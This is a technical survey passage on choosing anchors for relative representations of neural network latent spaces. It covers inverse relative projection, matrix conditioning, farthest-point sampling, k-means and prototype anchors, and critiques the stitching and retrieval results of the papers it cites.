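| ViT-small | 384 | 88.9 | 78.3 | 76.4 | 44.4 |

The CIFAR-100 scores fit their remark, but on ImageNet1k the classifier trained on ViT-base lost more than RexNet's did. Lost directions are also a poor explanation for the CIFAR-100 result. RexNet's own classifier lost only 1.8 points when it switched from ordinary to relative vectors, so the anchors had kept nearly all the information needed for the task. When RexNet supplied the encoder, the other three classifiers averaged a respectable 77.3. RexNet also differs from the others in architecture, which may matter more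 than its number of coordinates. Varying the number of anchors with RexNet alone would have settled the question.

### Inverse relative projection

Conditioning matters most when a method inverts A. *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2024) inverts A so that one network's encoder can feed another network's existing classifier, which expects ordinary vectors.

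1. Centre the vectors in each space and scale them to unit length.
2. Compute the input's similarities to the anchors in the source space, r = A₁x.
3. Find the vector in the target space that has those similarities to the target's anchors, y = A₂⁺r.
4. Restore the target's usual length and mean, estimated from its anchors.

Here A₂⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. It gives the least-squares fit and, if several vectors fit equally well, the shortest one. The vector's original length is lost, but Maiorca and colleagues found that the classifiers they tested mostly tolerate rescaled inputs.

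Like ordinary relative representations, this method avoids fitting a map for each pair of encoders, but it depends more heavily on the two spaces differing by a rotation. Suppose the target's vectors are M times the source's, ignoring the scaling to unit length. Step 3 requires (Ma)·y = a·x for every anchor a. With enough anchors, this forces Mᵀy = x, so y = (Mᵀ)⁻¹x, which equals the correct answer Mx only if M is orthogonal. Where M stretches the space by a factor of two, the method shrinks it by a factor of two. Least squares on the anchor pairs would recover M.

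Maiorca and colleagues start with d random anchors and use three devices to keep the inversion stable.

The first is pruning. They use farthest-point sampling, picking anchors one at a time, each as far as possible from those already chosen. The distance between two anchors is 1 − |cos|, so anchors pointing in opposite directions count as close, as they should, since one is the negative of the other. They stop when every remaining anchor is closer than δ to a chosen one. With δ = 0.7, no two chosen anchors have a cosine similarity above 0.3 or below −0.3. The nearly parallel pair in the example above is only 0.04 apart, so pruning would remove one of them.

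Pruning removes redundancy but also loses some directions. The second technique therefore repeats pruning from several random starts, reconstructs the target vector from each remaining subset of anchors, and averages the results. The third, anchor completion, runs each coordinate axis of the source space through the whole procedure and pairs it with its image, giving d new anchor pairs. This restores the original number of anchors and makes the new source anchors exactly perpendicular, but it cannot add information that the real anchors lack.

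They tested the first two techniques on CIFAR-100 with five image encoders and 768 anchors. When they inverted a representation back into the space it came from, averaging over subsets made little difference unless they had pruned heavily. Between different encoders, fairly strong pruning combined with many subsets worked best. The theory predicts this difference, because similarities within one space are exact and leave hardly any error to magnify, while similarities from two encoders always differ slightly.

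On TREC, the question-sorting dataset, accuracy was highest with few anchors and a low condition number. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that a stable inverse matters more than having many anchors. The experiment could not clearly separate the two effects, because the number of anchors and the condition number had a correlation of 0.93. Still, conditioning is the only obvious reason for fewer anchors to help. The number of anchors here is the number in each subset, and the averaged result uses several subsets, so it draws on more anchors than any one subset contains.

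The table shows stitching accuracy, averaged over 20 pairings per dataset, with eight subsets each time and δ between 0.65 and 0.75. Accuracy with ordinary vectors was close to chance.

| Dataset | Classifier with its own encoder | Inverse relative projection |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, coarse labels | 0.88 | 0.72 |
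| CIFAR-100, fine labels | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| TREC | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| N24News, news articles | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The method works, but it loses a good deal of accuracy. The Procrustes maps described earlier did better on both the coarse labels and TREC, although the two experiments were not identical. Fitting a map for each pair of encoders is probably better when that is possible.

In a test on translated sentences, Maiorca and colleagues mapped the encodings of Spanish, French and Japanese sentences into the space of an English encoder. The results had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true English encodings, but this is weak evidence that the mapping worked, because returning the average English encoding for every input would have scored about 0.96. Different English sentences already had an average similarity of 0.93 with one another, and unit vectors that similar have an average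 cosine of about √0.93, or 0.96, with their mean.

*Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization* (Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues, 2024) compares this closed-form inverse with a slower method for communication between devices whose networks were trained separately. One device sends a relative representation, and the other turns it back into a vector that its own classifier can use. The slower method starts from a random vector and takes 1,000 optimisation steps to bring its similarities to the anchors close to those received. The experiments used 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes.

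Accuracy rose with the number of anchors. The two methods did about equally well until the number became large, when the closed-form inverse lost accuracy. Hüttebräucker and colleagues attribute this to matrix inversion becoming unstable as the matrix grows. Size alone is unlikely to be the cause, since the theory predicts the problem when k is close to d and a recovery well beyond that point. The usual remedies are to discard the smallest singular values or to add a small penalty on the length of the solution. Either would be worth trying before removing anchors. The paper's formula, (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, exists only with at least d independent anchors. With fewer, implementers need the pseudo-inverse.

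The results also show that a classifier doesn't need exact reconstruction. Smaller reconstruction errors generally came with higher accuracy, but in many cases a less exact reconstruction gave better accuracy. If exact vectors matter, Euclidean distance is a better measure than cosine similarity, because distances to more than d suitably placed anchors determine a vector completely, including its length.

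### Measuring similarity with few anchors

Far fewer anchors are enough if the aim is only to measure how alike two latent spaces are. In *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters*, Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict how a physical system will evolve. In one experiment, they trained a simple feed-forward network on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, and compared its latent space with the system's true states. They computed the similarity of every sample to every anchor in both spaces, then correlated the two sets of similarities. They repeated this for anchor counts between 1 and 999, with 30 random draws at each count.

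With 16 or more anchors, the average correlation stayed at about 0.74, and adding anchors only reduced the variation between draws. Kucukahmetler and colleagues call even three anchors "relatively reliable". Three may be enough partly because the Lorenz system's state has only three dimensions, so applying that number to encoders of photographs or text is risky.

The control used different sets of anchors for the network and the true system. The correlation fell to about zero no matter how many anchors were used, so the 0.74 correlation depended on using corresponding anchors for both.

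A similarity score needs fewer anchors than stitching does because it is an average. Each random anchor gives a noisy estimate of the same overall agreement, so a modest sample estimates the average well. Directions in which the data vary little hardly affect the score. Stitching, however, has to work for individual inputs, and an input's class may depend on one of those directions. If the anchors miss it, measuring the others accurately will not make up for it.

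Kucukahmetler and colleagues used 80 anchors to measure similarity and only 32 for stitching, which seems to contradict this. But they trained the stitched networks on relative representations from the start, so each encoder could learn to fit the necessary information into those 32 numbers. Relative representations gave a lower mean squared error than ordinary vectors when stitching feed-forward networks together (0.38 against 1.66), but a higher one when joining a transformer's encoder to a feed-forward network's decoder (2.02 against 1.54). The researchers did not vary the number of anchors in this experiment, so the worse result could come from having too few anchors or from real differences between the two kinds of network.

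### The cost of more anchors

Pairing is usually the largest cost, except where both encoders can process the same inputs.

Using anchors takes little computation as long as the encoders are frozen. Each encoder processes every anchor once, and storing 768 anchors of 768 coordinates takes about 2.4 megabytes. Comparing a new input with all of them takes about 1.2 million arithmetic operations, far fewer than the 34 billion that ViT-base needs to encode one picture. Training the encoder takes more computation, and Moschella and colleagues point out that the amount depends directly on the number of anchors and how often they are updated.

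When the encoder and the classifier sit on different devices, each anchor also adds a number to every message. Fiorellino, Battiloro and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Relative Representations for Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications*, model this for a wireless device that encodes pictures and sends relative representations to a receiver. The delay for one picture is

N/f + kq/R,

where N is the number of processor cycles needed for encoding, f is the processor's clock speed, k is the number of anchors, q is the number of bits per similarity and R is the data rate. The power needed for transmission grows with 2^(R/B) − 1, where B is the bandwidth.

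The experiments used 32 bits per similarity and a bandwidth of 1 megahertz, and limited the average delay to between 30 and 60 milliseconds. With 768 anchors, a message would be 24,576 bits long and take about 25 milliseconds to send at 1 megabit per second. Sending twice as many similarities in the same time would require twice the data rate and three times the transmission power. A 768-anchor message would also be as long as an uncompressed picture from CIFAR-10, the dataset used in the experiments, which has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours of 8 bits each. Relative representations therefore save bandwidth here only with fewer anchors or fewer bits per similarity. Rounding each similarity to 8 bits would cut the message to a quarter of its length and change each value by at most about 0.004. This error would probably not harm a classifier trained on relative representations, but inverting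 a badly conditioned matrix would magnify it.

Fiorellino and colleagues' system chooses an encoder, anchor set, data rate and clock speed for each picture. The receiver keeps a separate classifier for each anchor set. The system picks the combination with the lowest weighted total of power, delay and lost accuracy, and it increases the weights on delay and accuracy whenever it has been missing its targets. In simulations with average accuracy targets of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, higher targets required more power for the same delay.

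This calculation uses average accuracy, measured beforehand on validation data. If a small anchor set fails completely on a rare class, the average barely drops, so the system may well choose that set to save power. The method also assumes that the data encountered in use resemble the validation data, which is not true once a held-out class appears.

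## Selecting existing inputs: random, clustered and farthest-point anchors

Most stitching experiments use randomly chosen anchors. Random selection takes little computation and works reasonably well, but it can pick near-duplicates and miss uncommon kinds of input. Other methods choose anchors by their labels, by how often they occur, or by where their vectors lie in a latent space. All of these methods pick from a fixed set of existing inputs, which *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) describes as a fundamental limitation of k-means selection and farthest-point sampling (FPS).

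Below, N is the number of inputs in the pool, d is the number of coordinates in the latent space, and k is the number of anchors.

### Methods that ignore the latent space

Uniform selection is the simplest method.

1. Number the inputs in the pool from 1 to N.
2. Draw k different numbers at random, each with the same chance.
3. Encode those k inputs with every encoder.

Uniform selection requires running each encoder only on the k chosen anchors, not on the rest of the pool. On average, it represents each kind of input in proportion to its share of the pool, though it does not optimise anything. The probability that a kind with share p supplies no anchors is about (1 − p)^k. With 300 anchors, this probability is 5% for a kind that makes up 1% of the pool and 74% for one that makes up 0.1%.

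Class-balanced selection takes equal numbers from each class.

1. Sort the pool by class label.
2. Divide k by the number of classes.
3. Draw that many inputs at random from each class, and encode them.

Drawing equal numbers of anchors from each class takes no more computation than uniform random selection, but someone has to label the pool. Every labelled class gets at least one anchor, provided there are at least as many anchors as classes. If 768 anchors are drawn uniformly at random from 1,000 equally common classes, about 464 classes will have none. Taking at most one anchor from each class reduces that to 232. Moschella and colleagues recommend drawing anchors from every class in classification tasks, although their main experiments used uniform selection. The guarantee covers only the labelled classes, so a rare breed within the class "dog" can still go without an anchor.

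Frequency selection suits words, which occur many times in a body of text.

1. Count how often each word occurs.
2. Discard the very commonest words, such as "the" and "of".
3. Take the next k words, or draw k at random from a longer list of common words.

Counting word frequencies takes one pass through the text and no encoding. One argument for using the most common words as anchors is that they appear often in both encoders' training data, so their vectors should be reliable. But this method does nothing to make the anchors different from one another. It also has no obvious equivalent for photographs, since almost every photograph is unique.

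### K-means selection

K-means selection places anchors in the middle of clusters.

1. Encode the whole pool.
2. Choose k starting points as the cluster centres.
3. Assign each input to its nearest centre.
4. Move each centre to the average of the inputs assigned to it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the assignments stop changing.
6. Take the input nearest to each centre as an anchor.

If c1, ..., ck are the centres, steps 3 and 4 reduce

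Σ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²,

the total squared distance from the inputs to their nearest centres. Neither step can increase this total, but the process may stop at a solution that is not the best one, so people usually run it from several starting points. Each round costs about Nkd multiplications. Using the centres themselves, without step 6, would give prototype anchors.

Because the total counts every input, crowded regions have the most influence on where the centres go. The theory of quantisation, which studies how to represent many points by a few, makes this more precise. With many centres, their density in a region is proportional to

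p^(m/(m + 2)),

where p is the density of the inputs and m is the number of dimensions they actually occupy. On a line, a region 100 times sparser than another of the same size gets about a fifth as many centres. In 20 dimensions, it gets only about one sixty-sixth as many, which is not much better than the one hundredth it would get from uniform selection. For high-dimensional data, k-means anchors may therefore be spread much like random ones.

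### Farthest-point sampling

FPS tries to leave no input far from every anchor.

1. Encode the whole pool.
2. Choose a starting input as the first anchor.
3. Record each input's distance to that anchor.
4. Add the input with the largest recorded distance as the next anchor.
5. Compute each input's distance to the new anchor, and replace its recorded distance if the new one is smaller.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are k anchors.

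The largest recorded distance at the end is the covering radius. Teofilo Gonzalez proved in 1985 that it is at most twice the smallest covering radius possible with k anchors.

To see why, suppose FPS ends with a covering radius of r. Some input is then at distance r from its nearest anchor. Each anchor is also at least r from all earlier anchors, because the largest recorded distance never increases as FPS adds anchors. Together, that input and the anchors make k + 1 inputs that are all at least r apart. For any set of k anchors, at least two of these inputs share a nearest anchor. Those two inputs are at least r apart, so they can't both be closer than r/2 to that anchor. Therefore, no set of k anchors can have a covering radius below r/2.

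The last step relies on the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The common cosine distance, 1 − cos, violates this inequality. Two steps of 45 degrees have a total cosine distance of 0.59, while a single step of 90 degrees has a distance of 1. The angle satisfies the inequality and ranks pairs in the same order as 1 − cos, so FPS picks the same anchors with either. The guarantee is therefore a factor of two for the angle, but a factor of four for 1 − cos, because 1 − cos is half the squared straight-line distance between unit vectors.

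FPS takes about Nkd multiplications in total, roughly as many as one round of k-means. With 50,000 photographs, 768 anchors and 768 coordinates, that is about 59 billion arithmetic operations, counting additions, which is less than ViT-base needs to encode two photographs. A hundred rounds of k-means would take as much computation as encoding about 170 photographs. For both methods, most of the computation goes into encoding the whole pool, though one can reuse the resulting vectors if the pool is also the training data.

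Faster approximations of FPS exist for very large pools. *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026), a study of streamed three-dimensional scenes, uses one whose running time grows nearly in proportion to N. This approximation organises the points into a tree, which usually helps much less when each point has hundreds of coordinates than when it has three.

### A worked example

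Suppose we want to choose three anchors from 100 inputs on a line. Ninety inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 9, nine are at 15, and one is at 20.

Starting from 0, FPS next picks 20, the farthest input. It then picks 9, which is 9 away from its nearest anchor, while the inputs at 15 are only 5 away from theirs. K-means splits the large group in two, because this lowers the total squared distance far more than separating 15 from 20 would. Its third centre is 15.5, the average of the last ten inputs, and the nearest input is at 15.

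| Method | Anchors | Covering radius | Average squared distance | Worst-covered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPS, started at 0 | 0, 20, 9 | 5 | 8.3 | The nine at 15 |
| FPS, started at 15 | 15, 0, 7.5 | 5 | 3.8 | The one at 20 |
| K-means | 2.2, 6.8, 15 | 5 | 1.8 | The one at 20 |
| Smallest possible radius | 4.6, 15, 20 | 4.6 | 6.2 | The one at 0 |

FPS and k-means have the same covering radius here but leave different inputs far from any anchor. The covering radius is the largest distance from any input to its nearest anchor, so it is the same whether one input or nine are that far away.

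The methods would differ more clearly with a fourth anchor. FPS started at 0 would put it at 15, giving every group an anchor. K-means would instead split the large group into three, and even its best solution would not give the input at 20 its own cluster until there were six anchors.

Uniform selection includes the input at 20 in 3% of draws and at least one of the inputs at 15 in about 25%. In 73% of draws, all three anchors come from the large group, and the input at 20 is on average about 13 away from the nearest anchor. If the three groups are labelled classes, taking one anchor from each selects the input at 20, one of those at 15 and a random member of the large group. The covering radius is then between 4.6 and 9.

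The second row of the table shows that FPS can miss an isolated input if it starts in the wrong place. *Test-Time Instance Selection for Improved Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2026), which uses FPS to choose patches from microscope images of tissue, calls it highly sensitive to its starting point. One of the paper's remedies is to start from the patch nearest the average, which makes the selection repeatable but not necessarily better. In the example, FPS would start near 5.6, then pick 20 and 0, and again leave the nine inputs at 15 uncovered. The factor-of-two guarantee holds wherever FPS starts.

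Similarities to d independent anchors determine the direction of any vector, so being far from every anchor does not by itself make an input unrecognisable. Good coverage may still help if two latent spaces match well only locally, because similarities to nearby anchors would then be more likely to agree. The comparisons below do not test this directly.

### The first comparison

Moschella and colleagues compared selection methods in an appendix to their original 2022 paper. They reused the photograph and word comparisons described earlier, with ten random seeds. The table gives the scores in each direction.

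| Comparison | Measure | Uniform | FPS | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-base to ViT-small | Jaccard overlap | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| | MRR | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| | Mean cosine | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| ViT-small to ViT-base | Jaccard overlap | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| | MRR | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| | Mean cosine | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| FastText to Word2Vec | Jaccard overlap | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
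| | MRR | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| | Mean cosine | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Word2Vec to FastText | Jaccard overlap | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| | MRR | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| | Mean cosine | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The methods differed most clearly in MRR on photographs, where FPS scored about 0.1 higher than uniform selection. The standard deviation between seeds was only about 0.01, so the gap was not due to chance. On words, all three methods had nearly the same MRR, perhaps because the scores were close to the maximum.

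According to the paper's summary, FPS has the best Jaccard and MRR scores everywhere and k-means has the best mean cosine. This slightly overstates the results for FPS, since k-means had the higher Jaccard overlap from FastText to Word2Vec and the MRR scores on words include ties. K-means also only tied with uniform selection on mean cosine for photographs. Moschella and colleagues call the results comparable across methods, which is fair for words but understates the difference in MRR for photographs.

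FPS lowered mean cosine even where it raised MRR. A lower mean cosine is not necessarily worse, since it can be high even between unrelated inputs. Retrieval depends on telling the representations of different inputs apart, and more varied anchors make that easier.

They also tested common words as anchors, after skipping the 400 most frequent. The paper describes these anchors as the k most frequent words, but the scores vary between seeds, so the researchers probably drew 300 at random from each list. From FastText to Word2Vec, MRR was 0.84 with the 1,000 most common words, 0.92 with the top 5,000 and 0.93 with the top 10,000, compared with 0.94 for uniform selection. The loss was much smaller from Word2Vec to FastText, where the 1,000 most common words scored 0.97 and uniform selection scored 0.98. Common words presumably do worse because they cover a narrower range of meanings.

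These scores don't measure stitching accuracy. MRR falls when one photograph of a frog is mistaken for another, but a classifier may still be right because it only needs to identify the class.

### Retrieval and stitching can disagree

Retrieval and stitching accuracy came apart in experiments by Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*. They kept the idea of anchors but replaced cosine similarity with a distance that depends on what a decoder does with the vectors. Draw a straight line from the input's vector x to the anchor's vector a, and mark T + 1 evenly spaced points on it, from γ₀ = x to γ_T = a. If D is the decoder, the distance is

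Σ ‖D(γⱼ) − D(γⱼ₋₁)‖, summed over j from 1 to T.

This approximates the length of the path the decoder's output follows as its input moves from x to a. Two vectors are therefore close if the decoder gives nearly the same output for everything between them. For pretrained image encoders, Yu and colleagues used two kinds of decoder, a classifier and one that learned to tell individual images apart. For the second kind, they measured distances on a sphere.

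The experiments used four encoders and uniformly sampled anchors, 1,000 for ImageNet1k and 500 for the other datasets. CUB contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird. The table gives average stitching accuracy and the average of a symmetric MRR, which treats the two spaces alike.

| Dataset | Measure | Cosine similarity | Distance from classifier | Distance from image-recognising decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
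| CIFAR-10 | MRR | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| | Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| CUB | MRR | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| | Accuracy | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet1k | MRR | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| | Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

On CIFAR-10, the distance with the lowest MRR had the highest stitching accuracy. On ImageNet1k, the ranking by accuracy was the reverse of the ranking by MRR. These experiments changed the similarity measure rather than the anchors, but they show that better retrieval does not always mean better stitching, so the MRR gain from FPS in 2022 is not enough reason to expect higher accuracy.

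In an appendix, Yu and colleagues compared anchor selection methods on stitching. They had to align several encoders at once, so they combined anchors from all of them.

1. Run FPS or k-means separately in each encoder's latent space, selecting a fixed number of inputs each time.
2. Combine the selected inputs into one pool.
3. Draw the final anchors from this pool at random.

They present accuracy and MRR for both methods as heat maps covering every pair of encoders, but do not say whether either beat uniform selection. These results probably come from CUB, since the ablation experiments concentrated on it.

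Combining the selections in this way also weakens them. On CUB, the anchors came from a set of 2,000 images. If each of the four encoders selected 500 images and the selections overlapped only by chance, the combined pool would contain about 1,370 images, over two-thirds of the original set, and a random draw from it would be close to uniform selection. An unusual image selected by a single encoder would have a 37% chance of becoming one of 500 final anchors, compared with 25% under uniform selection. If the encoders agreed on most of the images, the final anchors would keep more of each encoder's selection. Either way, the random draw in step 3 removes the guarantee on the covering radius.

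When the similarity measure works well, selecting anchors more carefully may improve results only a little. Yu and colleagues tested their distance measure on pairs of autoencoders, using five random anchor sets of each size. Scores varied less between sets than with cosine similarity, and in one timing test the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) reached 0.96 with 20 anchors and 0.998 with 50.

Another option is to use more random anchors instead of selecting them carefully. On CUB, accuracy with cosine similarity rose from 0.43 with 200 uniform anchors to 0.53 with 500 and 0.56 with 1,000. If paired inputs are easy to get, adding anchors may be simpler than running FPS.

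### Evidence from texts and medical codes

Two other studies compared selection methods within a single latent space, so they can show how much useful information a set of anchors keeps, but not whether two encoders produce similar relative representations.

*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) used relative representations to make text vectors easier to interpret. Each coordinate is the text's similarity to a known anchor text, so a reader can see what a high value means by reading the anchor. The paper chose anchors from about 6.8 million sentences and compared farthest-point sampling (FPS), uniform selection and k-means with 20 to 800 anchors. FPS generally did best and k-means worst, while uniform selection caught up with FPS at 800 anchors.

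Wang and colleagues suggest that random anchors can cover the edges of the space once the dimensionality is high enough. However, this experiment changed the dimensionality of the relative representation by changing the number of anchors, while the encoder's own space stayed at 1,024 dimensions. A simpler explanation is that 800 reasonably varied anchors capture most directions in that space, so careful selection adds little. With 50 anchors, each redundant one wastes a larger share of the set.

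They attribute the poor results of k-means to its cluster centres being too similar. This is consistent with how k-means works, because averaging removes what is unusual about each text, and the input nearest the average tends to be typical.

Texts of up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) also worked clearly better as anchors than longer ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that long texts have more complicated meanings and contain more noise, and they removed long texts before running FPS in their main experiments. Cleaning the pool first seems especially sensible with FPS, because a corrupted or very odd input is likely to be far from everything else and so be selected early.

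*xMICD* (Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues, 2026) compared FPS with something close to class-balanced selection on ICD codes, the standard codes hospitals use to record diagnoses. Medical classification systems already sort these codes into groups, and from each group the researchers took the code most similar on average to the others. One system gave 209 anchors and another 553. They then ran FPS to select the same numbers of anchors without using the groups.

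They represented each patient by the similarities between the patient's diagnoses and the anchors. They rescaled each diagnosis's similarities to run from 0 to 1, then kept the highest value for each anchor across the patient's diagnoses. Two kinds of model used these values to predict five outcomes, such as death in intensive care or a return to the emergency department within 72 hours. The score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

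The choice of anchors made almost no difference. In 19 of the 20 comparisons at equal numbers of anchors, AUC differed by at most 0.006. In the exception, a neural network predicting death in intensive care from 209 anchors had an AUC of 0.824 with the medical groups and 0.807 with farthest-point sampling.

FPS preserved the original geometry better. Vatiwutipong and colleagues computed the similarity between each pair of patients under each representation, then correlated these values with similarities computed from the original vectors. The correlation was 0.80 with FPS, 0.74 with the 553 groups and 0.65 with the 209 groups. The better match did not lead to better predictions. The experiment had no uniform or k-means baseline, so it is unclear whether either careful method was worth the extra effort.

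### Selecting anchors for a translation map

A translation map, by contrast, is fitted to its anchors, so they should resemble the inputs it will later translate. FPS selects unrepresentative inputs by design. In the example on a line, the three FPS anchors have a standard deviation of 8.2, compared with 4.2 for all 100 inputs. If the type of map being fitted can relate the two spaces exactly, this does no harm, and widely spaced anchors can even make the fit more precise. But if it can relate them only approximately, or if the vectors of unusual inputs are less reliable, a few extreme anchors can make the map fit most of the data worse.

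*The Multipath Blind Spot* (2026) compares ways of choosing anchors in a related problem. A frozen network estimates the relative depth of each point in a photograph of a room. To convert its output to metres, one fits a scale and an offset to a few points of known depth, which serve as the anchors. One of the methods compared is stratified sampling, which divides the available points into groups and draws from each. The table gives the average error as a share of the true depth.

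| Anchor selection | 5 anchors | 25 anchors | 50 anchors | 100 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.142 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.113 |
| Stratified | 0.132 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| FPS | 0.252 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.160 |

FPS was clearly worse for every number of anchors. Even with 100, its error was larger than that of random selection with five. According to the paper, the frozen network already captures the structure of the scene, so clever placement adds little. That explains why nothing beat random selection by much, but not why FPS did so badly. It may be because the most distant points are also the ones where the network or the depth measurement is least accurate.

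Fitting two numbers is much easier than fitting a map between spaces with hundreds of coordinates, where redundant anchors do more harm. Even so, the result is a reason to compare farthest-point sampling (FPS) with uniform selection before using FPS to fit a map. One could also keep a uniform set and add a few anchors from regions it misses.

### Which latent space to use

K-means and FPS each select anchors in a single latent space, but stitching involves at least two, so one must be chosen. If the spaces differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, the choice does not matter, because all distances change by the same factor. FPS with the same starting input then selects the same anchors in either space, and k-means has the same best solution. Otherwise, the choice matters to the extent that relative distances differ between the spaces. For example, two words might be far apart in FastText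 but close together in Word2Vec, so using both as anchors would look useful in FastText but be nearly redundant in Word2Vec. Moschella and colleagues do not say which space they selected in.

The easiest option is to select anchors in one encoder's space and use the same inputs for every encoder. Wang and colleagues selected all their anchors in the space of AnglE, then computed similarities to them with AnglE and two other text encoders, SBERT and ModernBERT. The table compares each encoder's ordinary vectors with relative representations from 500 anchors. The tasks were judging how similar two sentences are, finding relevant documents and grouping texts by topic, each scored out of 100.

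| Encoder | Similarity, ordinary | Similarity, relative | Retrieval, ordinary | Retrieval, relative | Clustering, ordinary | Clustering, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | 85.9 | 82.8 | 56.2 | 46.7 | 42.1 | 38.7 |
| SBERT | 80.0 | 78.6 | 48.3 | 43.2 | 38.9 | 39.4 |
| ModernBERT | 85.1 | 79.5 | 50.8 | 35.8 | 41.6 | 33.4 |

SBERT lost less than AnglE on all three tasks, and even gained slightly on clustering, although the anchors were selected in AnglE's space. This is mild evidence that anchors can transfer from one encoder to another, since AnglE should have lost the least if selecting in another encoder's space did serious harm. ModernBERT lost the most, perhaps because the anchors suited it badly or because its vectors are poorly centred. Repeating the selection in each encoder's own space would have distinguished between these explanations.

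For some methods, one of the spaces clearly matters more. Inverse relative projection, for example, inverts the matrix of anchors in the target space, so anchors that are nearly parallel there magnify errors even if they are well spread in the source space. For this method, it makes sense to select anchors in the target space, or at least to check the condition number of that matrix.

Another option is to run FPS once with a distance that takes both spaces into account. First divide the distances in each space by their average, so that they are on the same scale. Otherwise an encoder whose vectors are all close together will have little influence. Then combine an input's two distances to an anchor into one. Suppose two candidates have these distances to the only anchor chosen so far:

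| Candidate | Distance in space A | Distance in space B | Larger | Average | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Using the larger distance selects the first candidate. The larger distance obeys the triangle inequality if both original distances do, so the covering radius, measured in whichever space is worse, is again at most twice the best possible. But this rule tends to select inputs on which the encoders disagree, and similarities to such an anchor may disagree as well. Using the smaller distance selects the second candidate and avoids anchors that are redundant in either space, but the guarantee no longer holds. Using the average is a compromise that keeps the guarantee for the averaged distance. None of the experiments above compared these rules, so choosing the average is a guess.

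Anchors can be selected in both encoders' spaces only if both encoders exist at the time. Encoders added later have to use the existing anchors, because changing the anchors would mean retraining every classifier that relies on them. If more encoders may be added, it is probably safer to select anchors in the spaces of several different encoders at the start than to fit them closely to one.

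## Averaging inputs into anchors and learning anchors by optimisation

An anchor can be a single encoded input, the average of several inputs' vectors, or a point found by optimisation, because computing a similarity only requires a vector in each latent space. The difficulty with averaged and optimised anchors is keeping them parallel, so that each anchor's vectors in the two spaces represent the same thing.

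### Prototype anchors

K-means cluster centres are natural candidates for anchors, but each centre is a vector in the coordinates of one encoder, and usually no input encodes to exactly that vector. A second encoder takes photographs or sentences as input, so it cannot process the centre. Moving the centre into the second space would require the translation that the anchors are supposed to provide. K-means selection avoids this problem by using the real input nearest to each centre, and Hüttebräucker and colleagues avoid it with prototype anchors.

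1. Encode the pool with one encoder, and divide the vectors into as many clusters as there will be anchors.
2. Draw five inputs at random from each cluster.
3. Give the same groups of five inputs to every encoder.
4. Have each encoder encode the inputs itself and average its own five vectors. Each average is an anchor.

If the two spaces differ by a rotation, a stretch or a shift, the average of the transformed vectors equals the transformed average, so prototypes correspond as well as single inputs do. This no longer holds in general if the relation is curved. Suppose each space has one coordinate and the second encoder outputs the square of the first. Inputs at 0 and 2 in the first space average to 1, so their average in the second space should also be 1, but they lie at 0 and 4 there and average to 2. Inputs at 0.9 and 1.1 also average to 1 in the first space, and their average in the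 second is 1.01, which is close to the correct value. This is a good reason to average inputs from the same cluster, since they lie close together.

There is another reason, which concerns noise. Treat each encoded input as a sum c + u + e, measured from the mean of the whole space. Here c is the centre of its cluster, u is whatever else both encoders record about that input, and e is an error peculiar to one encoder. If the errors are independent, averaging n inputs divides their expected squared length by n. It also shrinks u, so the ratio of the shared part to the error, in squared length, becomes

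(n‖c‖² + ‖u‖²) / ‖e‖².

If c and u are equally long, averaging five inputs triples this ratio. If the inputs are drawn at random from the whole pool, c is zero and averaging shrinks the anchor as fast as its error, so the ratio does not improve. The smaller error does not make cosine similarities more accurate, because they do not depend on the anchor's length.

Hüttebräucker and colleagues tested prototypes on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They took several encoders pretrained on ImageNet, trained a classifier for each, and clustered the sending encoder's embedding space. They used two similarity measures, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance divided by the average length of the anchors. Prototypes gave higher accuracy than random anchors in almost all the experiments, but the results appear only as curves, so the gain is hard to quantify.

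The experiment also had no k-means selection or FPS baseline, so clustering alone, without averaging, might explain the improvement. Prototypes also used five times as many shared inputs as random anchors. The comparison is fair if message length is the main concern, but it favours prototypes if paired inputs are scarce. Hüttebräucker and colleagues reported results only for groups of five. They point out that k-means assumes the encoder represents similarity as Euclidean distance, and that another clustering method might do better.

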